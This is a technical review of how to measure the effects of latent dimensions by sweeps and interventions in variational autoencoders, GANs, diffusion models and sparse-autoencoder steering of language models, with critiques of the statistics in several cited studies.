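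The two-output decoder from earlier has rows of (22.5, 5.625) and (0, 1.41). The fraction is 0.90 and the coverage is 1, but only the first row has entries that reach $\tau$, so $K_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 and the index is 0. If the experimenter keeps the same decoder but sweeps $z_2$ over a range four times as wide, its row becomes (0, 22.5), both dimensions count toward $K_{\mathrm{eff}}$, and the index rises to 0.78.

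Collapsed dimensions can also inflate the index. Suppose two active dimensions have identical, even rows and eight others have collapsed. The active pair contributes no separation, but each of the 16 pairs that match an active dimension with a collapsed one counts as fully separated. The fraction is $16/18$ and both corrections are 1, so the index is 0.89 even though the two active dimensions affect the same features equally. Leaving collapsed dimensions out of the sums would give the correct value of 0.

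The index can be perfect even when each dimension controls more than one thing. If one dimension changes age and income while another changes height and weight, their features don't overlap and the index is 1. With images, a well-disentangled model can score low because position, size and rotation all affect the same pixels. Lang and colleagues' own model scored 0.184 on handwritten digits and 0.116 on celebrity faces.

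They tested the index on two simulated tables with known factors, comparing six models with two older scores, the classifier-based one from Higgins and colleagues and a similar one from Kim and Mnih. For the table with 15 columns and four factors, the results were:

| Model | LSSI | Higgins score | Kim–Mnih score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE (Lang and colleagues' model) | 0.891 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
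| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Standard VAE | 0.544 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The table doesn't support Lang and colleagues' description of the relationship as consistently monotonic. DIP-VAE-I is third by LSSI but last by the Higgins score, and the β-VAE is last by LSSI but third by the Kim–Mnih score. The rank correlations are about 0.65, which is weak evidence with six models. In the larger table, the β-VAE is clearly last on all three scores, but the other five models all scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the Higgins and Kim–Mnih scores, which therefore barely separate them. LSSI can identify a very poor model, but these results don't show that it can rank good ones.

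Lang and colleagues call the index a "non-causal" proxy. They explain that disentanglement in the strongest sense means recovering independent or causally meaningful factors, and that showing a model has done this generally requires known factors, interventions or further assumptions about the domain. The penalties used to train such models also target statistical independence, not causal recovery. A sweep is an intervention on the decoder, so the FVH-LT matrix contains causal effects on the outputs, but it doesn't link those effects to the process that produced the data.

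Lang and colleagues also calculate the index from a sparse regression that predicts posterior means from the input features. This version tests the encoder. For their model of football match statistics, the index was 0.455 from the regression and 0.132 from the sweeps.

### Matching dimensions across training runs

Retraining the same model can change all these scores. Swapping two latent dimensions or reversing the sign of one, in both the encoder and the decoder, leaves the loss unchanged because the prior is symmetric. The random starting weights therefore determine each dimension's role.

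The standard normal prior is also the same in every direction, so it doesn't prevent the axes from rotating. Rotating two axes by 45 degrees could turn separate controls for horizontal and vertical position into two diagonal ones. Duan and colleagues cite work by Rolinek and colleagues showing why VAEs often avoid such rotations. The encoder gives each dimension its own independent variance, which pushes the decoder to separate factors by how much they affect the reconstruction. This pressure should disappear when two factors affect the reconstruction equally.

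Lang and colleagues match dimensions across runs greedily before averaging their matrices. They first use KL divergence to split each run's dimensions into informative and uninformative groups. The run with the most informative dimensions becomes the reference. For every other run, they correlate its informative rows with those of the reference, match the pair with the highest correlation, remove both, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a threshold. They match the remaining dimensions at random.

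Greedy matching can produce a poor overall pairing. Suppose the first reference dimension correlates at 0.95 with dimension A of another run and at 0.90 with B, while the second correlates at 0.90 with A and 0.10 with B. Greedy matching pairs the first with A, which leaves the second with B at 0.10, although swapping the matches would give 0.90 for both pairs. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing, but Lang and colleagues point out that on its own it would also force matches between uninformative dimensions. One could apply it only to the informative dimensions and then drop weak matches. It would be better to report the correlations of the matched pairs and to leave unmatched dimensions out of the average rather than pair them at random.

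Scores can vary widely between runs. In Roy and colleagues' 2025 study, three β-VAEs trained on dSprites with β = 4 and different random seeds had DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471. In a separate test with one seed, raising β from 4 to 8 lowered the score from 0.471 to 0.384. They attribute the drop to a conflict between keeping and suppressing dimensions, but it is less than a third of the range between seeds, so random variation may explain it.

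Duan and colleagues developed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which scores models by the agreement between runs. It assumes that disentangled models resemble each other apart from the order and sign of their dimensions, while entangled models differ. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) also describes this assumption. For each pair of runs, UDR compares every latent dimension of one with every dimension of the other over the same inputs. The score is high if each informative dimension strongly matches only one dimension in the other run. Across 3,600 models trained on two datasets with known factors, with 50 seeds for each setting, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings from scores that use the known factors. Those scores correlated with each other at 0.67. In one test, UDR's correlation with a known-factor score was 0.51 with five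 comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) chooses its settings by comparing ten pairs of runs from five seeds, on the grounds that there seems to be no unsupervised way to tell good seeds from bad ones.

Measuring agreement between runs has its own biases. Duan and colleagues warn that UDR can't detect a single good model among bad ones, and that models that learn only some of the factors often score higher than models that learn all of them. Runs can also agree because they all learned the same mixture of factors. If nearly all the bright squares in the training data are large, every run may learn a single dimension that controls both brightness and size, and retraining on that data won't separate them.

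## What effect scores tracked in trained variational autoencoders

Roy (2025) introduced causal effect strength (CES) in *Causal Intervention Framework for Variational Auto Encoder Mechanistic Interpretability*, and compared it across a trained standard VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE, the last of which penalises statistical dependence between latent dimensions. The FactorVAE had the highest average CES (4.59) and the highest disentanglement score (0.084), while the β-VAE had the lowest of both (3.43 and 0.051). The two scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the three models. Roy concluded that good disentanglement needs strong causal effects.

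Roy and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in an expanded version of the study. They trained six kinds of VAE on five image datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. The datasets were dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). Every model had ten latent dimensions and was trained for 30 epochs. On dSprites, the β-VAE with β = 4 had an average CES of 5.02 and a DCI disentanglement score of 0.305, compared with 8.23 and 0.100 for the standard VAE. They describe this as a trade-off that holds in every dataset they tested, in which greater disentanglement comes with weaker effects.

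### The claimed trade-off

The main evidence is a correlation between CES and DCI of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. The study covered 90 models, but both figures can be reproduced from architecture averages alone, five for dSprites and four for 3DShapes. The 3DShapes figure leaves out DIP-VAE-II, a variant that penalises correlations between latent dimensions, although it had the highest DCI on that dataset (0.867). Without the β-VAE, the dSprites correlation weakens to about −0.42, and four unrelated points would give a stronger correlation more than half the time.

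The five averages come from fewer than five different models. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the β-TC-VAE, which splits the KL term into three parts: the information that the latent vector carries about the input, the dependence between latent dimensions (total correlation), and the mismatch between each dimension's aggregate posterior and its prior. The method gives total correlation a weight above 1 and leaves the other two weights at 1. Roy and colleagues set all three to 1, so the parts add up to the ordinary KL term and their β-TC-VAE has the same objective as the standard VAE. The two models' DCI scores on 3DShapes were 0.681 and 0.669, a difference that reflects noise rather than any effect of penalizing total correlation more heavily. The −0.98 therefore rests on three distinct objectives.

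FactorVAE may not have differed much from the standard VAE on dSprites either. Raising its penalty weight from 10 to 80 left DCI between 0.130 and 0.138 and CES between 7.65 and 7.68. Roy and colleagues suggest that FactorVAE's second network, which estimates the dependence between dimensions, saturated early in training. They had also capped the penalty to keep training stable, and a capped penalty may give the model no gradient.

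A sweep over β gives better evidence that the two scores can move in opposite directions. As β rose from 1 to 16 on dSprites, CES fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1 and DCI rose, with one reversal, from 0.094 to 0.573. But β could lower CES without any help from disentanglement. Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, solved the linear case exactly. If the data have variance $v$ along one of their principal directions, the decoder has noise variance $s^2$ and the prior has variance 1, the slope that the decoder learns for that direction is

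$$\sqrt{\max(0,\; v - \beta s^2)}$$

With $v = 5$ and $s^2 = 1$, the slope is 2 at β = 1, 1 at β = 4 and 0 for β ≥ 5. The formula contains no term for disentanglement, so some of the fall in CES is due to the larger β alone.

The other datasets don't support a general trade-off. CelebA and SmallNORB show no such correlation between CES and DCI. On CelebA, the standard VAE had the best DCI, and in the one seed for which both values are available, it also had a higher CES than FactorVAE (15.9 against 14.4). On MPI3D, DCI was infinite for several models because collapsed dimensions left rows of zeros in the matrix used to compute it, so Roy and colleagues had to use other scores. Between datasets, the trend is positive. Models of 3DShapes have higher CES and DCI than models of dSprites, though the CES difference partly reflects the three colour values per pixel in 3DShapes.

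Which model ranks highest also depends on the disentanglement score. On 3DShapes, DIP-VAE-II led on DCI, but the β-VAE led on the mutual information gap (0.169 against 0.089), which measures how much more one dimension reveals about a factor than the next-best dimension does.

Three seeds are also too few for DCI. The β-VAE's three scores on dSprites vary so much that their average of 0.305 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.70, which includes the standard VAE's 0.100. The sweep over β used only the seed with the highest of the three scores. CES generally varied less between seeds. For FactorVAE on 3DShapes, for example, it had a standard deviation of 0.55 around an average of 21.3.

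Roy and colleagues also used CES to count active dimensions, with a fixed threshold of 1. By this count, the β-VAE kept eight of its ten dimensions on MPI3D and seven on SmallNORB. They conclude that only the β-VAE switches dimensions off, but their table shows that the standard VAE and FactorVAE each kept nine of ten on SmallNORB. The threshold is also much harder to pass on SmallNORB, where the standard VAE's average CES is 3.4, than on 3DShapes, where the average is 23.5. Counting active dimensions by their KL would avoid this problem.

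### Discrete codes

Roy and colleagues report that the VQ-VAE's CES is nearly zero on every dataset, as it was on dSprites. The other available values are much higher:

| Dataset | VQ-VAE | Standard VAE, one seed | VQ-VAE as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.17 | 7.86 | 2% |
| CelebA | 2.27 | 15.86 | 14% |
| 3DShapes | 9.42 | 23.46 | 40% |
| SmallNORB | 1.82 | 3.44 | 53% |

A codebook with two entries, (0, 0) and (2, 1), shows why the share can vary so much. If the encoder maps an input to (0, 0) and the experimenter raises the first coordinate before quantisation, the nearest entry is still (0, 0) up to a value of 1.25, and the output does not change. Beyond 1.25, the nearest entry is (2, 1), and the output jumps. The second coordinate passed to the decoder also changes from 0 to 1, although the experimenter kept it fixed, so this is not really a sweep of one latent dimension. The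 score depends on how often the sweep crosses a boundary between entries and on how different the entries on either side are.

The CES of a VQ-VAE also depends on the arbitrary scale of its latent values, because the model has no normal prior to keep that scale near 1. If the codebook entries were (0, 0) and (20, 10), and the decoder divided its inputs by ten, the model would produce the same images, but a sweep from −3 to 3 would never reach the boundary between them. A low CES for a discrete code may therefore mean only that the codebook entries are far apart.

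Setting the coordinate after quantisation would ensure that the change reaches the decoder, but most of the resulting vectors would not be in the codebook, so the decoder would not have been trained on them. Swapping whole codebook entries, the positive control suggested earlier, avoids both problems, but the effect cannot then be assigned to a single coordinate.

### β-VAEs on tabular data

For the 2026 study, Roy and colleagues trained five kinds of VAE on four tables and dSprites, again with three seeds, for a total of 75 models. The tables were Adult Income (about 100 columns after encoding), Credit Default (23), Bank Marketing (about 50) and Wine Quality (11). All the models were fully connected networks with ten latent dimensions, and CES used the calibrated range. The β-TC-VAE's weight on total correlation was now 6, and its CES was well below the standard VAE's (0.124 against 0.168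 on dSprites).

The most dramatic result concerns the β-VAE, again with β = 4:

| Dataset | CES, standard | CES, β-VAE | Squared error, standard | Squared error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine Quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| Credit Default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

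On Adult Income, CES fell by a factor of 260. The three seeds gave the same reconstruction error to three decimals, as expected if the decoder ignored its latent vector and always produced the column averages. CES and reconstruction error agree here that the decoder very likely uses none of its ten dimensions, so CES can detect complete collapse.

The dSprites row is harder to interpret because its errors and CES values are too large for pixels that kept their original values of 0 and 1, as Roy and colleagues say they did. With those values, a model that always drew a black picture would have a squared error of about 0.05 for a white shape of 200 pixels, but every trained model has an error about five times as high. Moving the shape to a completely new place would change 400 of 4,096 pixels, an average change of 0.10, but the average CES of the standard VAE is 0.168. Roy and colleagues seem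 more likely to have standardised the pixels at some stage. If so, the comparison between tables and images is fairer than their description suggests, because a unit of change would be one standard deviation in both.

They attribute the collapse to the mixture of column types in tables. *CardiCat* (2025) likewise describes mixed tables as difficult for VAEs and a standard normal prior as a poor fit for them. But the theory of collapse points to a more specific cause. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives that a nonlinear VAE collapses completely when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. In a test on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero at a noise variance of 1. In Wang and Ziyin's linear model, β multiplies the noise variance $s^2$,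 so a direction disappears when $\beta s^2$ exceeds its variance.

Whether β = 4 causes collapse therefore depends on how strongly the columns are correlated. Suppose $s^2$ is 0.5, which gives a variance threshold of 0.5 at β = 1 and 2 at β = 4. A table of 100 standardised, uncorrelated columns has a variance of 1 in every direction, so an ordinary VAE can encode some of the directions but the β-VAE collapses completely. If the 100 columns are instead copies of a single quantity, one direction has a variance of 100, and raising β to 4 has little effect. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as do a customer's bills in successive months, which may be why dSprites and Credit Default were least affected. Roy and colleagues make a related argument about redundancy in images, which they could test directly by computing these variances for each dataset.

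VAEs trained on images can collapse too. Wang and Ziyin's nonlinear models of handwritten digits collapsed completely at a β of about 5. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) reports that only 13% of an ordinary VAE's latent units were active, and that lowering β increased this share. Roy and colleagues call the collapse "modality-dependent", which seems premature because their study has one image dataset and one value of β. They acknowledge both limits and suggest trying β values from 1.5 to 8 to see whether the decline is gradual or sudden. In the linear theory it is both, since each slope shrinks gradually until β reaches that slope's threshold. Roy and colleagues' advice to avoid β-VAEs on mixed tables is sound for β = 4, but a smaller value might cause no trouble.

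### Reconstruction error as mechanism or confound

Over all 75 models, CES has a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error. One possible objection is that CES only measures how well a model reconstructs its data, using more computation than necessary. Roy and colleagues reply that poor reconstruction is the mechanism by which the β-VAE fails, not a confound. They argue that a strong KL penalty limits what the latent vector can carry, which causes poor reconstruction and, in turn, low CES.

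The start of that chain is convincing, but the last step is not, because reconstruction can get worse without changing the effect of any dimension. Adding 0.5 to every output of an unbiased decoder raises the squared error by 0.25 but leaves CES unchanged, since the constant cancels when two outputs are compared. Giving the decoder another input's latent vector would also ruin the reconstruction without changing the decoder. Low CES and high error are better understood as two results of a decoder that makes little use of its latent vector.

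In a well-trained model, they are nearly the same measurement. Li and colleagues show that, for squared error, the best decoder outputs the average of all the inputs that could have produced a given latent vector. If the decoder does this, the error for each output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x - D(z))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(D(z))$$

when $z$ is a sample from the posterior. A model with a high error must therefore produce outputs that hardly vary, and a sweep over familiar latent values can't change them much. In the linear example above, the error is 1 at β = 1 and 4 at β = 4, while the squared slope is 4 and then 1. The two always add up to the data variance of 5. A strong negative correlation between CES and error is what one should expect before training a single model.

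Roy and colleagues offer three observations to support treating CES as separate from reconstruction error. The best is that models with similar errors can differ in CES. On Credit Default, the standard VAE has an error of 0.246 and a CES of 0.160, FactorVAE has 0.247 and 0.157, and DIP-VAE-II has 0.259 and 0.183. DIP-VAE-II has the strongest effects of the three but the worst reconstruction, so CES must depend on something besides reconstruction error.

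CES may be tracking how evenly a model spreads its effects across outputs. Suppose four independent, standard normal latent dimensions each control one of four outputs with a slope of 1. The mean absolute slope of each dimension is 0.25. If the latent space is rotated so that every dimension affects every output with a slope of 0.5 or −0.5, the model generates the same distribution of outputs and reconstructs equally well, but each mean absolute slope rises to 0.5 and CES doubles. Under this norm, an entangled model can therefore score higher than a disentangled one without having more influence over its outputs. On tables, DIP-VAE-II had the lowest disentanglement score for groups of columns among the five models (0.080), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

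CES separates the models in nine of eleven significant comparisons, but those comparisons pool all five datasets, with 15 pairs of models each. It is therefore a mistake to cite them as evidence that CES separates the models on dSprites, where all the models have similar errors. dSprites alone has three pairs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test used for the comparisons can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with three pairs. The dSprites errors also aren't similar enough to rule out the confound. They range only from 0.245 to 0.271, but the five architecture averages still have a correlation of −0.85 with CES.

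Roy and colleagues report that the architectures keep the same order, with smaller differences, after they subtract the part of CES that a linear regression on the errors predicts. This supports their case a little. But for a given arrangement of effects, CES grows with the standard deviation of the outputs, which is the square root of the explained variance, so the relationship is curved and a linear correction can't remove it completely.

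No dimension of the Adult Income model controls the output, whatever caused the collapse, so the confound doesn't affect that finding. It does affect claims that one architecture organises its latent space differently from another. Those claims should be tested by comparing models with the same reconstruction error, which would require training each architecture with several values of β and of the other penalties. The study used only one setting for each, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of penalty from the effect of its strength.

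### Accuracy, specificity and pooled datasets

Roy and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict how useful a model is. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each model's latent vectors and measured its accuracy and its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. CES had a correlation of −0.282 with accuracy. They suggest this is because a responsive decoder may encode variation unrelated to the classes. Specificity, which measures how concentrated a dimension's effect is among the outputs, had a correlation of 0.460 with AUC and −0.542 with robustness.

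A simpler explanation is that the 75 models come from five datasets with different classification tasks. About three quarters of the people in Adult Income are in the lower income class, so even a completely collapsed model can reach about 75% accuracy by always predicting that class. A model with much stronger effects can have lower accuracy on a dataset with more balanced classes. Pooling two such datasets would produce a negative correlation even if CES and accuracy rose together within each one.

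Specificity is especially prone to this problem because it depends on the number of outputs, which ranges from 11 to 4,096. Its standard deviation was at most 0.002 for any architecture on dSprites, but between 0.021 and 0.026 on the tables, where the figures combine four datasets. Much of the variation in specificity therefore probably comes from the choice of dataset. A correlation of 0.460 would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 75 independent models, but could easily do so with five independent datasets (p ≈ 0.44). The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases. Subtracting each dataset's average from both variables before computing the correlation would remove the problem. Leaving out irrelevant datasets would also help. The reported correlation of 0.377 between CES and a measure of unequal treatment between demographic groups includes models trained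 on wines and white shapes, which have no demographic groups.

The same dependence affects the comparisons between architectures. Seven of the nine significant CES comparisons have a corrected p-value of 0.003, the lowest possible with 15 pairs after correction for 50 tests. All 15 pairs therefore differed in the same direction, which is good evidence about these five datasets. For a claim about tables in general, the independent cases are the datasets, and with only five this test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.06.

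Roy and colleagues nevertheless advise practitioners to choose between architectures by specificity, and they recommend DIP-VAE-II for tabular data. Their own averages make it hard to follow both recommendations. On tabular data, the β-VAE has a specificity of 0.048 and DIP-VAE-II has 0.042, so choosing between them by specificity would select the β-VAE, which collapsed.

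## Sweeps in GANs, diffusion models and language models

A VAE's encoder provides posterior means and variances, which help an experimenter choose anchors and sweep ranges. GANs and diffusion models usually have no such encoder, and language models don't build their text from a short latent vector. For these models, the experimenter must first decide which numbers inside the model to treat as latent dimensions, then find another way to choose anchors and ranges.

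### GANs and their latent spaces

A GAN's generator is trained on latent vectors drawn from a prior, usually a standard normal. A new draw from the prior resembles the training inputs, so it makes a good anchor, and a range of −3 to 3 suits every coordinate. But changing one coordinate among many has little effect. StyleGAN, a widely used family of image generators, has 512 latent coordinates. Each adds 2 to the expected squared distance between two random latent vectors, so the vectors lie about 32 units apart, while a full sweep of one coordinate covers only 6.

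Early researchers therefore looked for directions that combine many coordinates. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) lists several such studies from 2020 and 2021. One of them, GANSpace, applied principal component analysis to intermediate latent vectors inside the generator. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes GANSpace directions that change a face's age, expression or hairstyle. However, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) points out that many GANSpace directions remain entangled. Principal components are the directions along which the vectors vary most, and such a direction need not control a single property.

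A mapping network turns the input vector $z$, in the space $Z$, into an intermediate vector $w$, in the space $W$. Both vectors have 512 numbers. Changing one coordinate of $z$ generally changes every coordinate of $w$, so sweeps in the two spaces test different things. $W$ has no prescribed distribution, so to set a sweep range there, an experimenter can draw 10,000 values of $z$ from the prior, pass them through the mapping network, and compute the standard deviation of $w$ along each coordinate or direction.

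*Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) compared the two spaces by following gradients towards a target attribute of an eye image. Image quality and identity preservation did not differ significantly, but the search reached its target faster in $W$. This result is weak evidence about single-coordinate sweeps, because a gradient can adjust all 512 coordinates at once to compensate for entanglement.

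The generator uses $w$ in every layer, but an experimenter can also give each layer its own value of $w$. This extended space is called $W+$. *Bridging the genotype-phenotype gap with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) moves images along directions in both $W$ and $W+$ to visualize traits it has linked to genetic variants. In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026), traversals at different depths also produced interpretable changes in appearance. But ordinary training gives most or all layers the same $w$, so a $W+$ vector with different values across layers may be off-support even if each value is common on its own.

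Single-channel control is finer still. In each layer, a learned linear map converts $w$ into a separate scale for each channel, or feature map. An experimenter can set one scale and leave the others fixed, whereas changing one coordinate of $w$ usually changes many scales at once. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman proposed these scales as disentangled controls in *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), which *DragGANSpace* (2025) cites. Channels can differ greatly in their usual spread, so each needs its own range, again estimated from samples.

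### Diffusion models: fixed noise and the choice of timestep

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. According to *SCALEX* (2025), reusable directions are hard to find in these models because generation takes repeated steps and is guided by several inputs. Researchers have intervened on the noise, the numerical representation of the prompt, and activations inside the denoising network. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) instead computes directions from the weights of the layers that relate parts of the image to each other, then shows a row of images edited at different strengths.

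As in a VAE sweep, the noise must stay the same throughout. This includes the starting noise and, for samplers that add fresh noise at each step, the later noise too. *PreciseEdit* (2026) shares the same noise samples across the conditions it compares, to reduce random differences between them. Suppose a property of the image has variance $\sigma^2$ over noise draws, and its values under two conditions have a correlation of $r$ when the noise is shared. The variance of the difference is then

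$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

compared with $2\sigma^2$ for separate noise. At $r = 0.95$, one shared pair is worth 20 separate ones. The experimenter should still average over many noise draws, because each draw is only one anchor.

An existing image can also serve as an anchor. The usual method adds noise up to a chosen timestep $t$ and then runs the denoiser from there:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

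Here $x_0$ is the original image (or a compressed version of it), $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls as the timestep rises. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) finds that, under a linear approximation, the expected distance from the original is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Lowering $\alpha_t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore more than double this distance, even if the latent dimension under test had no effect. The right reference output is the same image, noised and denoised with the same noise but without the intervention.

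*Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) avoids random noise by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the image to an intermediate timestep, chosen so that the object's identity is destroyed but the layout, contours and colours remain. A sweep from this starting point can reveal effects on the object's identity but would probably understate effects on layout.

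The timestep of the intervention also matters. *ELROND* (2026) shifts the representation of one word in the prompt. For large models, it computes its directions only at the noisiest timestep, because the prompt has most of its effect at the start of sampling. *CASL* (2026) shifts an internal activation at every sampling step from $t = 999$ to $t = 500$. The effects of these roughly 50 shifts accumulate, so a strength of 1 in *CASL* is not comparable to a single shift of strength 1. *CASL* describes the early generative dynamics as unaltered, which is hard to reconcile with edits that begin at the first sampling step. Sweeping the strength separately at several timesteps would show when the model responds to the direction.

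### Sparse autoencoders as a source of latents

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, and single coordinates of this vector seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, give the standard form:

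$$z = \phi(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $\phi$ sets most of the latents in $z$ to zero. Column $j$ of $W_d$ is latent $j$'s direction, $d_j$, and $z_j$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. In the main comparison, the dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active for each token.

These latents have no normal prior. Their most common value is exactly zero, and in most SAEs they can't be negative. There are also more directions than coordinates in $h$, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. To set latent $j$ to a value $v$, an experimenter replaces the activation vector with

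$$h' = h + (v - z_j)\,d_j$$

and runs the rest of the language model. The SAE's matrix $W_d$ and the remaining layers together play the role of the decoder in a sweep.

This formula keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE did not reconstruct. Replacing $h$ with the edited reconstruction would change the output even if $v$ equalled $z_j$. Some studies, such as *Steering LLMs?* (2026), set the latent to a chosen value, while others add the same multiple of $d_j$ at every token. The choice seldom matters for most latents, because they are zero at nearly every token before the edit.

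Adding a multiple of such a direction is a form of steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering one latent usually has side effects. It measures how widely the change spreads to other latents (a kind of selectivity) and whether the effect keeps the same direction in different contexts.

### Setting the strength

The coefficient on $d_j$ is hard to interpret without the length of the activation vector. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), one model's activations had an average length of 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the generated text. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 would make the prompt activations 1.18 times as long and the generated-text activations 1.55 times as long. The study measured a ratio of 1.57 for the generated text at a coefficient of −1,000, so the same coefficient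 lengthened the activations proportionally more there than over the prompt. As a control, the study steered an unrelated latent by the same amount.

Standard deviations are an awkward unit for sweeping latents that are usually zero. If a latent equals 10 for 1% of tokens and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is about 1. A sweep of three standard deviations from zero would only reach about 3, less than a third of the latent's value when active.

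Many experimenters therefore use multiples of the latent's maximum activation over a set of texts. Setting the latent between zero and that maximum keeps its own value within the observed range, although its combination with other latents may still be unusual. Adding the maximum to a latent that is already active goes beyond that range. A high percentile would be more stable than the maximum. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead uses multiples of the largest activation of any latent in the current vector. Any multiple above 1 makes the chosen latent the strongest, but the dose then varies from token to token.

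### Discovery scores and steering responses

When there are thousands of latents, researchers usually choose candidates before steering. They rank latents by a discovery score, which measures how closely a latent's activation follows some behaviour across ordinary prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether changing high-scoring latents also has strong effects. They used four language models, each with one SAE, on tasks such as naming the language of a country.

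In one example, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent instead raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues selected this example to illustrate the contrast, so the systematic comparison is better evidence.

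That comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. For each candidate latent, they shifted the activation vector in both directions along $d_j$ and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer per unit of shift. They used the standard deviation of the activation vector's component along $d_j$, which avoids the problem with latents that are usually zero. For shifts of one standard deviation, the median rank correlation between discovery score and response was between 0.03 and 0.20 for the four models.

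They also computed a first-order estimate, the average slope of the output $F$ along the latent's direction:

$$g_j = d_j^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(h)]$$

This gives an estimate for every latent from one backward pass per prompt. The table shows how often each method gave the top rank to the latent with the largest response. Choosing at random would be right in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations.

| Size of shift | Discovery score | First-order estimate |
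|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 3 | 19 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 17 |
| 1 maximum activation | 3 | 16 |
| 2 maximum activations | 4 | 10 |
| 5 maximum activations | 2 | 5 |

The perfect result in the first row is unsurprising, because a slope and the response to a small shift are nearly the same measurement, and Guo and colleagues computed both on the same prompts. The decline at larger shifts is more informative. The estimate still has a clear advantage at a shift of one maximum activation, but at five it does little better than chance. At five, the response differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 65% to 74% of the candidate latents, depending on the model.

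In a second test, Guo and colleagues used one set of prompts to choose latents and another to measure their effects. They chose groups of up to ten latents and set all the latents in each group to zero together. The groups chosen by slope had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than those chosen by discovery score in 23. However, the confidence interval for the average advantage over discovery score includes zero. The test also gives the slope method an advantage because it measures the combined effect of a group, and only the slope method deliberately picks latents that push the answer in the same direction.

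A discovery score can fail for the same reason as a probe: a latent can correlate strongly with the output without influencing it. Discovery scores can still narrow down the candidates, as long as researchers then intervene on those candidates to determine which ones control the output.

### Dose curves and their controls

A plot of response against steering strength is often called a dose curve. Many studies test only one dose. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers every latent at a strength of 5 and uses another language model to judge whether the text has moved towards the expected concept. A latent that fails this test may have no effect, or it may need a different dose. The study also samples text randomly, so two outputs could differ even without steering.

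Testing both directions is a useful minimum. Zeng and colleagues amplified and suppressed latents associated with helpful or harmful responses, and a language model compared each new response with the original. With their own method, the steered response won 62.5% of comparisons after they amplified helpful latents and 35.0% after they suppressed them. The harmful latents showed the reverse pattern, as expected. None of the four other SAE methods followed the expected pattern in all four tests. With one of them, the steered response won only 26% of comparisons after helpful latents were amplified, so steering probably damaged the text whatever the latents represented.

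In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models use an internal direction for the size of numbers when they compare two quantities. Cacioli found this direction with a linear probe, shifted activations along it at four doses for 200 comparison prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the answer, using ten random directions for comparison. In layer 5 of a Llama model, the average change was 0.028, compared with 0.007 for random directions (a ratio of 4.07), and the response changed steadily with dose. In layer 23, where distances between activations best matched the logarithmic scale of the numbers, the ratio was only 1.22 and the dose curve was flat.

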